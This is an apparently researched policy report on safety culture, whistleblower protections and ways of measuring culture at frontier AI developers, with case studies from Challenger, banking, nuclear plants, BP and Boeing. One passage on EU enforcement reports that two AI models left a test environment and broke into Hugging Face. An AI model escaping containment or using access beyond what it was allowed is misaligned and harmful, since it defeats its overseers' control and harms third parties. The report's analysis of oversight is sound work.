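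An investigation into a company's risk culture would probably be indirect. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, sets out the EU AI Act's enforcement powers article by article. If the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, suspected that researchers at a signatory were afraid to report problems, it could use Article 91 to request the company's survey results and its records of key decisions and of how it handled internal reports. It could also use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself and Article 93 to order the company to correct any problems it found. Article 101 provides for fines.

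The Commission could still fine the company for its conduct only if the company had breached the Act. According to the drafters, even full adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention culture, so a frightened workforce would matter mainly as evidence that the company's risk assessments were unreliable. A refusal to supply requested information would be simpler to penalise, because the Act allows fines for the refusal itself.

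The AI Office also has limited staff, with 36 people in its model evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission has since gained a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, which gives it one source of information that does not depend on company disclosures.

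### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It has the most detailed whistleblower provisions of the five texts, but does not require a safety culture.

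Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Nor may it use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 goes further than the EU's indicator on retaliation because it expressly protects an employee who speaks only to her boss.

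The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who finds a test result on Friday that nobody can explain is covered if she works on safety evaluations, but may not be if she works on billing and noticed the result by chance. California's general whistleblower law would protect her for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but generally not for reporting something dangerous and legal. This is a serious gap, because a safety culture depends partly on people outside the safety team noticing problems.

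Large developers must also provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report such concerns anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, although it need not share a report with anyone that report accuses of wrongdoing. These deadlines make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a concern, but they do not require the company to agree with it.

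An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because employers seldom put in writing that they are punishing someone for speaking up. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, with names removed. The summary should give outsiders a rough idea of how often people use the new protections, though a low number, as with an internal channel, could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they were reluctant to report them.

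SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that ensure staff put it into effect. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the law provides some of the outside enforcement that a company's own promises lack. But the company writes the framework and may later weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

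### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

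The Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. An early version of the bill did, but the legislature removed them. Staff in New York instead rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers every industry. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This applies whether or not safety is part of their job. The engineer who works on billing would therefore have clearer protection in New York than in California, but she would lack SB 53's right to an anonymous channel with monthly updates.

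Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that its system meets the standard. No EU or US law requires frontier developers to be certified, but business customers may ask for it.

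The standard mentions culture in a note to its clause on leadership. According to the note, top management can demonstrate commitment by encouraging and modelling a responsible approach to AI. Notes in ISO standards explain requirements but do not add to them, so an auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring this one. The binding requirements are easier to audit. For example, top management must set an AI policy, and people who work for the organisation must be aware of it and know how they contribute.

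A control in the standard's first annex requires the organisation to define and put in place a process for reporting concerns about its role in an AI system, throughout the system's life. Guidance in a second annex recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, protection from reprisals and a timely response. It also recommends that contractors as well as employees have access to the process. A company that followed all of this would have a channel that is in some respects better than SB 53 requires, but the guidance is only advice. The company may also leave out the control itself if it justifies the omission in a document listing the controls it has adopted.

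Certification involves some checks on practice. The organisation must audit itself, and when it finds that it hasn't met its own requirements, it must deal with the consequences and consider how to remove the cause. However, an auditor could certify a company whose reporting channel had never received a report, if the process existed and staff knew about it.

### What would satisfy each requirement

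The table sorts the provisions by the minimum that would satisfy a reasonable inspector. Most require only a document or an activity. Allowing staff to challenge decisions counts as an activity, for example, because a company could hold a meeting where staff object and still launch on the planned date. Only the EU's survey indicator depends on what staff perceive, and a signatory may leave it out.

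The provisions in the last group depend on a company doing something it would not otherwise have done. A company does not have to change course after every report, because a thorough investigation may rightly conclude that a concern was mistaken. But if it has received dozens of reports over several years and has never delayed or altered anything, an inspector has good reason to doubt that it acts on them. Only one entry in this group comes from a provision about culture. The others concern release conditions, compliance with published frameworks and the correction of faults.

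| What would satisfy it | Text | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A document | GOVERN 4.1, suggested actions | Policies on early involvement of risk staff, effective challenge, incentives, whistleblowers and prevention of harm |
| A document | GOVERN 4.1, questions | Records of testing, incident manuals and procedures for reporting near misses |
| A document | Measure 8.3 | Annual notice of an accessible whistleblower policy |
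| A document | SB 53 | A published safety framework and a notice of whistleblower rights |
| A document | RAISE Act | A published safety framework |
| A document | ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI policy and a defined process for reporting concerns |
| An activity | GOVERN 4.1, questions | Information-sharing practices that staff widely follow |
| An activity | Measure 8.3 | Leaders explain the framework, staff can challenge decisions, and risk assessors have independence and suitable incentives |
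| An activity | Measure 8.3 | Staff use reporting channels, and the company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities |
| An activity | SB 53 | An anonymous channel with monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and no retaliation |
| An activity | ISO/IEC 42001 | Staff awareness of the AI policy and regular internal audits |
| A staff perception | Measure 8.3 | Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns |
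| A changed decision | Measure 8.3 | The company acts appropriately on internal reports |
| A changed decision | EU code, outside Measure 8.3 | The company holds back a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable |
| A changed decision | SB 53 and RAISE Act | The company follows its published framework even when that delays a release |
| A changed decision | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company corrects departures from its own requirements |

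## Critical thinking as a property of an organisation

NIST asks organisations to foster "critical thinking", but the phrase can mean three things. The first is a person's skill at reasoning, such as spotting that a conclusion does not follow from a test result. The second is a person's willingness to use that skill at work when staying quiet would be easier. The third is an organisation's ability to change a decision in response to a good objection.

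A company can improve its employees' skill in critical thinking through hiring and training, and their willingness to voice it by protecting people who speak up. Neither will help much if the people in charge can ignore what they hear. The company then has to change who decides, or what decision-makers must do when someone objects.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had distrusted the O-rings for some time. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center,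 that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

On the afternoon before the launch, the engineers learned that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26°F (−3°C). According to their testimony to the Presidential Commission, they told NASA by teleconference that evening that cold hardens rubber, so an O-ring would take longer to move into place. Boisjoly compared it to forcing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A short delay mattered because the joint opened slightly as the pressure rose. Boisjoly was fairly comfortable about the seals during the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, but not during the next 160.

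The engineers' main evidence came from the coldest previous launch, in January 1985. They calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) during that launch. Gas had blown past the primary seals in two joints and left jet-black grease behind them. Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

NASA's managers had some reasonable objections. Gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to. He had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October. An O-ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, although in a test rig rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation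 but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers. They told NASA the data were inconclusive and recommended a launch.

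The engineers had enough skill to identify the danger, though they could have argued their case better. They compared two flights with damaged seals but also needed to look at the flights without damage. Investigators later found damage on all four flights with the coldest joints, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. That omission does not explain the reversal, because Lund had already accepted the engineers' conclusion. During the break, old tests reassured the managers because O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Those tests showed how much damage a seal could survive, but not how slowly a cold one would move.

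The standard of proof had also changed. Contractors normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. Lund testified that his team had instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, but could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have met this standard. Five of the seals held the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

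The objection also never reached the people with the final say. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to pass it to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the seals. Aldrich also did not know that NASA had formally restricted launches the previous July because of seal damage, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Kroll and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's term for such a pattern, the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it yet.

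The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. This judgement calls for a little caution because it is easy to make after a disaster, but the process gave the decision-makers no chance to learn those facts.

The engineers' willingness to object did not last the whole evening either. When Reinartz asked at the end whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly felt he had done all he could, and he told the commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He was right about that, but the managers could have told the engineers what evidence would persuade them, and told Aldrich that the engineers still disagreed.

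### Effective challenge

US bank regulators were using the term "effective challenge" more than a decade before NIST recommended it to AI developers. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), widely known as SR 11-7, defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". The models here are quantitative tools, such as a formula for estimating how many borrowers will default. By this definition, even an excellent critique is not effective challenge if the model needed changing and the critique didn't lead to changes.

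Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), another bank regulator's version of the same text, explains what supports each condition.

Reviewers have stronger incentives to criticise a model when they work separately from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward them for it. Users often know a model well, but the regulators were wary of relying on them because users tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. A product manager at an AI company might likewise look for flaws in a safety test that blocks her launch but not in one that the model passed.

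Competence means having the technical knowledge to analyse the model. Without it, reviewers can confirm that a report has every required section but cannot tell when its central assumption is false. They may also raise so many mistaken objections that developers stop taking review seriously.

Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. In *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an opinion article for the trade publication Risk.net, anonymous bank staff who lack this influence say senior leaders note their warnings but rarely act urgently unless a regulator steps in. They also say that when a model gives an inconvenient answer, some banks press the reviewers until the result looks better. A few anonymous accounts cannot show how common this is. The same people praised some banks, notably Barclays and JP Morgan, for taking their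 work more seriously.

A company cannot make up for a missing condition by strengthening another. Boisjoly and Thompson had the competence and the motive to object, but they lost their influence when Mason turned the question into a management decision. Additional experts on rubber would probably have lost their influence too.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but changes the conditions for it. Reviewers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

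The new guidance keeps competence and influence almost unchanged but replaces incentives with independence. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old guidance dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Under the new guidance, the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly right, because a separate department can still do careless work, but structure and pay affect whether a reviewer wants to be rigorous, especially when a harsh finding would cost colleagues money. The new guidance only briefly mentions that developers and reviewers may have conflicting incentives.

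It is also weaker in enforcement and scope. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said in April they planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

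This affects AI developers indirectly, because NIST's Playbook still lists SR 11-7 as a reference, and a developer that looks it up will find a withdrawn text. The original three conditions remain more useful for diagnosing a weak review, because "incentives" directs attention to what a reviewer gains or loses by objecting.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A company that hears too few objections in meetings may appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

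In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from eight bands of $75,000. Nemeth knew from earlier testing that participants would favour a low figure. The messages they saw were pre-programmed. Two of the other members always appeared to agree with the participant. In one condition, the third member agreed too. In another, that member sincerely favoured a high figure, and in another, the experimenter had asked that member to argue for a high figure as devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

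Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position, so the devil's advocate seems to have strengthened the view the role was meant to test.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, which tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter worked for the experimenters and typed the same script in every condition. She played a sincere dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three, where her own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then proposed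 as many solutions as they could.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate did not have this effect, whatever the group knew about her real opinion. This was true even when everyone knew she believed the argument the experimenter had asked her to make. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

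These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached the right decision. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested decisions more directly. Group members received different pieces of information, so they could find the best answer only by pooling them. Groups whose members disagreed before the discussion solved the problem more often, even when no member had started with the right answer. This supports Nemeth's view that dissenters can be useful even if they are wrong.

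Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the evidence against devil's advocates as mixed. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups with a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing option, but only if their members had started with different views. A devil's advocate may therefore help a group use existing disagreement but do little for a group that agrees.

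Nemeth is also sceptical of red-teaming, which she treats as another form of role-play. Her experiments do not quite support this, because they held the arguments constant, whereas a red team can produce new evidence. If a tester gets an AI model to reveal instructions for a weapon, the developers have a problem whether or not the tester already believed the model was unsafe. The findings apply better to someone who only argues in a meeting, and for that role a company should find an employee who already doubts the plan. Kroll and colleagues similarly recommend giving "curmudgeons", their word for pathologically critical thinkers, a respected place and reasons to keep complaining.

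### The premortem

In a premortem, a project team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It is meant to make it acceptable to voice doubts by asking everyone to find problems, so that nobody has to be the lone dissenter.

Advocates' frequent claim that premortems improve people's ability to identify the causes of failure by 30% overstates the findings of a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that the study compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein later described the result as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons.

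Suppose a team would normally list ten ways for a product launch to fail, and a premortem raises this to thirteen. The meeting was well worth holding if one of the extra three is a serious fault in the monitoring system, but the team is no safer if all three are variations on "we ran out of time". The study does not show which is more likely. It also did not test whether premortems make projects succeed, because it was a study of imagination done before Klein introduced his method.

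Later results are mixed. Gandhi (2021) reports four experiments with 2,345 online participants, who predicted sports results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Compared with imagining success, a premortem made people less confident, which is useful if they were overconfident. But it also made them more biased in how they explained their results, and no more likely to act to improve those results. Real project teams might behave differently, because their members can hold each other to what they said. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but a company should require somebody to follow up the problems the team lists.

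### Psychological safety

A team will not hear from its dissenters if they are afraid to speak. In 1999 Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. The idea came partly from her earlier research on hospital errors. She used a short questionnaire to study 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing mistakes.

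An organisation needs to support critical thinking because the person who objects takes most of the risk. An engineer who questions a release may annoy her manager today, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. If she stays silent, her manager may take her silence for agreement, as Reinartz did on the teleconference. People whose job is to spot problems can also be afraid to speak up. The Federal Reserve had told banks to practise effective challenge, but its internal watchdog found a similar problem among its own staff who supervise large banks. How comfortable they felt sharing their views depended on how their leaders managed them (Federal Reserve OIG, 2016).

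But psychological safety concerns what happens to people who speak up, and a company can treat them kindly while ignoring what they say. Hardy testified that nobody on the Challenger teleconference was restrained from expressing a view, and Boisjoly did express his. Feeling safe also does not make people competent. A relaxed team may share a blind spot, or avoid hard questions because its members like one another. Edmondson has stressed that psychological safety does not mean lowering standards.

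### A team that argues freely and never changes its plan

Suppose an AI company has a release committee that hears 40 objections in a year. The members are experts, they argue openly, and nobody suffers for it. The company still releases every model on the planned date and in the planned form. The members are clearly skilled and willing to argue, but it is harder to say whether the committee can change its mind.

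All 40 objections might have been mistaken. If each independently had a 10% chance of justifying a change, the chance that none did would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 13%. Real objections are not independent, since twenty may repeat the same unfounded worry. The record is therefore suspicious, but it does not prove that the committee ignores good arguments.

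Another possible explanation, and a more encouraging one, is that developers expect hard questions and fix problems before the committee meets. The committee would then be influencing decisions even though its minutes recorded no changes, because the changes would appear in earlier drafts of the plan.

If the drafts show no such changes, the committee may be good at producing different views but bad at combining them. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, separated the two abilities in a laboratory experiment with twelve groups of four students in each condition. Disagreement widened the range of perspectives that a group considered, while a step-by-step recap of the discussion helped groups combine them. The samples were small and the participants were students, but a chair could easily try a similar recap by going through the objections in turn and asking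 what each one implies for the release.

Committee members may also have no real part in the decision. *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001) found that teams with more dissent were more innovative only when their members had a large part in decisions. If an executive has promised customers a release date and the committee can only comment, better discussion will not help. The company has to let the committee delay the release, or send its unresolved objections to someone who can delay it.

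One way to distinguish these cases is to ask the committee, before it sees the test results, what finding would make it delay the release. If the members name one and it never turns up, an unchanged plan is no cause for alarm. If they cannot name one, the engineers are in much the same position as Boisjoly, who was asked for proof without being told how much would be enough.

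## Measuring culture by surveys, interviews and site visits

Outsiders can rarely observe a company's release committee for a year, so most attempts to measure safety culture start by asking staff about it. A questionnaire is cheap and produces numbers that a company can compare over time. But it records only what staff are willing to say, and researchers disagree about how much their answers reveal about the risk of a serious accident. Interviews and site visits cost more but can uncover problems that a questionnaire misses.

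### How a climate survey is built and scored

Edmondson's scale for psychological safety is a good example because it has only seven items. Before writing them, she observed and interviewed members of eight teams at a furniture manufacturer and noted how they talked about trust and fear. Each item is a statement that team members rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

Four of the statements are positive: it is safe to take a risk on the team, members can bring up tough issues, nobody would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, and the team values the respondent's skills. The other three are negative: the team holds mistakes against people, members sometimes reject others for being different, and it is difficult to ask for help. Because the two kinds are mixed, someone who agrees with everything does not get a high score.

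To score the scale, a researcher subtracts each answer to a negative statement from 8, then averages all seven numbers. Suppose an engineer answers 2, 1 and 2 to the negative statements and 6, 5, 6 and 6 to the positive ones. Her reversed answers are 6, 7 and 6, so her total is 42 and her score is 6.

Researchers then check whether the items measure the same thing, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Edmondson's seven items had an average correlation of about 0.40, which gives an alpha of 0.82. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. A high alpha does not show that the items measure the right thing, because seven differently worded questions about whether people like their manager would also have a high alpha.

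A team's average score is meaningful only if its members broadly agree. If half a team answers 1 and the other half answers 7, the average of 4 matches no one's answer. Researchers therefore calculate an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between teams rather than within them. Among the 427 people in Edmondson's 51 teams, it was 0.39 for psychological safety but only 0.03 for how motivated each person felt. She expected this difference because psychological safety, unlike individual motivation, is supposed to be a property of the team.

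The same figure can be used to calculate how many respondents are needed for a team's average to be reliable. With an intraclass correlation of 0.39, four respondents are enough to reach the usual reliability standard of 0.70. If only 6% of the variation lay between teams, a team would need almost 40.

Edmondson also asked people outside each team, such as managers who received its work, to rate how much the team learned. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 with the team's own psychological safety score. This is better evidence than comparing two sets of answers from the same people, although she studied one company at one time and could not show what caused what.

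### Why reasoning tests do not measure an organisation

To measure critical thinking, a company could instead give its staff a reasoning test. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which some employers use in hiring, has multiple-choice questions on drawing inferences, recognising assumptions and evaluating arguments. In the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, people read about everyday situations, such as a doubtful claim about a study, and respond in their own words before choosing from a list of answers.

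Both tests measure how well a person reasons when asked to. A company could average its employees' scores, but the average would mostly reflect whom it had hired and trained. It would stay the same if the company moved the power to delay a launch from its safety team to its sales department.

Morton Thiokol's staff would presumably have scored the same on a reasoning test before and after the break in which the company reversed its advice on the Challenger launch. Marking an argument as weak on a test also carries none of the risk of objecting to a manager at work. Reasoning tests are better suited to checking whether training has improved people's skills.

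### Whether climate scores predict accidents

In 2009 Christian and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on the causes of workplace accidents. Across six studies, groups with better safety climates had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 15% of their variation. For individuals' own perceptions of the climate, the correlation was only −0.14, based on 27,639 people.

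Climate correlated much more strongly, at about 0.5, with how safely people behaved. But in the studies of individuals, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents came from the workers themselves. A worker who wants to make a good impression may praise the company's safety and also claim to follow every rule, which would inflate the correlation.

Many studies also compared a climate survey with earlier accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated these from studies that counted injuries after the survey. In ten studies covering 251 groups, a group's past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with its later climate. In eleven studies covering 448 groups, a group's climate had a correlation of −0.24 with its later injuries. Injuries therefore predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but the researchers called the difference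 very small, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely.

More importantly, the influence could run both ways. Staff may think well of their company's safety because nobody has been hurt lately. This is a serious problem for a company whose worst possible accident has never happened, because its staff could give it high scores for years without learning anything about how it would handle a real danger.

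More encouragingly for surveys, Beus and colleagues found that staff perceptions of managers' commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, stronger than the −0.22 between past injuries and those perceptions. These perceptions were also the only part of safety climate that predicted injuries fairly consistently across studies. A company with room for only a few survey questions should therefore ask about managers' commitment to safety.

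Two of their other findings affect how a company should use a survey. Scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so a survey goes out of date. Questionnaires that included questions about how dangerous the job was correlated more strongly with past injuries, but this is misleading because a firefighter's job is dangerous however good the fire service's safety climate is.

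The injury figures are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers may fail to report up to two thirds of injuries, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. Where workers are afraid to speak up, the official record may therefore show fewer injuries than occurred. Edmondson found a similar problem in hospitals, where better-led teams appeared to make more errors, probably because their members were more willing to report them.

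### The survey of US nuclear plants

Injury rates are a poor guide to the danger of a reactor accident, as they were to the danger of an explosion at BP. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) therefore compared survey results with measures of how well nuclear plants were running. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, which owned the survey data.

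In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people from each site to take the survey, 6,333 in all, and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 of the country's 65 sites. They then removed items that people found confusing or repetitive, leaving 60 of the original 110. The remaining items covered nine topics, such as management commitment, training and willingness to raise concerns.

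They compared each site's average with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. These included emergency reactor shutdowns, human errors, impurities in the plant's water systems, and workers' safety complaints to the NRC. The overall score had statistically significant correlations with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, nearly all between −0.26 and −0.45. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons on average, so the relationship is probably real, but it is modest, and only three measures correlated significantly with the score in both years. The rate of workplace accidents did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year.

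The 2011 results may not show that the survey can predict a plant's performance, because a plant that was running badly in 2010 was probably still running badly a year later, and its staff would have known about the problems when they answered the survey. The researchers did not test whether the survey added any information beyond a plant's previous record. They warned that a single survey could not establish cause and effect. Some of their measures also depended on NRC inspectors' judgements about the behaviour behind a fault, so comparing these measures with the survey partly meant comparing two opinions about the same culture.

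One of the nine topics was a questioning attitude, which is also among the NRC's traits of a positive safety culture. Sites that scored lower on it tended to have more complaints to the NRC, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. This is among the most direct evidence that a survey can detect something like critical thinking in an organisation. But the published sample item is about whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect nuclear safety. Staff could promptly report familiar faults without ever questioning an assumption, as happened with the leaks at Davis-Besse.

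The least useful topic was personal responsibility, with items such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Almost everyone strongly agreed, so the average was 6.54 out of 7, and the scores were barely related to most of the performance measures. People readily endorse such statements about themselves, so surveys should instead include questions about what happens around them, such as whether their manager thanked the last person who delayed a project.

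The published figures also imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites, so most of the disagreement was among people at the same plant. Morrow and colleagues could still compare sites because they had an average of 46 respondents at each, but a site's average is a poor guide to what any one worker there thinks. They add that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and that a survey is not a full assessment.

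### Snorre A

On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, an oil and gas platform off Norway, and surrounded the platform. According to World Oil (2008), most of the crew left by helicopter, while about 35 people stayed to regain control even though an explosion could have killed them all. They broke several safety regulations to restore the main power and eventually stopped the gas by pumping drilling mud into the well.

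Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compared their results with two investigations of the accident. The survey results were broadly favourable, but the investigators described a very different organisation. Norway's petroleum safety regulator found serious failures at every stage of planning and carrying out the well work. People had not followed the company's own requirements, had assessed risks poorly and had worked without adequate barriers against a blowout.

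This comparison calls for caution. Investigators who know an accident has happened look for failures and usually find some, and they might have found many on platforms that had no blowout. Both accounts could also be accurate. A crew may look after one another, wear protective equipment and trust their supervisors while the people planning a well take too many risks, and a general questionnaire would mainly pick up the crew's behaviour.

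Snorre A shows that a good score is weak evidence against a major accident. One case cannot overturn an average across many studies, though, and a correlation of −0.24 allows many exceptions. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses counted ordinary injuries, such as cuts and falls, which are common enough to analyse. Disasters such as blowouts and reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to calculate a comparable correlation.

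### BP's refineries and Boeing

After the Texas City explosion, BP appointed the independent panel that traced its workers' fatigue to management. The panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, surveyed the workforce at BP's five US refineries, interviewed employees at different levels, held public meetings, read company documents and sent technical experts to examine the plants. It reported in January 2007.

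The survey showed large differences between refineries. Cherry Point, in Washington State, had the most positive culture, while Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked trust and open communication between managers and workers. Managers also tended to be more positive than the operators and maintenance staff who ran the equipment. But at all five refineries, the panel found cases where people tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about the risk of a major accident. Anyone relying only on the survey might have concluded that Cherry Point had little to fix.

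An expert panel on Boeing, which reported in February 2024, found a similar disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Boeing had policies and reporting channels, but some interviewees, including employees who did safety certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, doubted that these would protect them from retaliation.

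Managers often have a more positive view of safety culture than the people doing the work. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports this pattern, with rare exceptions, in surveys at organisations that ran reactors, handled nuclear materials or cleaned up contaminated sites. A gap therefore doesn't prove there is a crisis, but a large one deserves investigation. Managers may know about improvements that staff have not yet seen. Staff are also most likely to hide bad news from managers, so a company should be especially wary of a survey that only managers have answered.

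### An IAEA-style assessment

The IAEA sends teams of foreign experts to review nuclear plants, usually for about three weeks and at the invitation of the host government. According to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a safety culture assessment includes watching people work, reading documents, interviewing and surveying staff, and examining the organisation's past decisions. Assessors look at factors such as leaders' commitment, training, communication, risk reporting and resources for safety.

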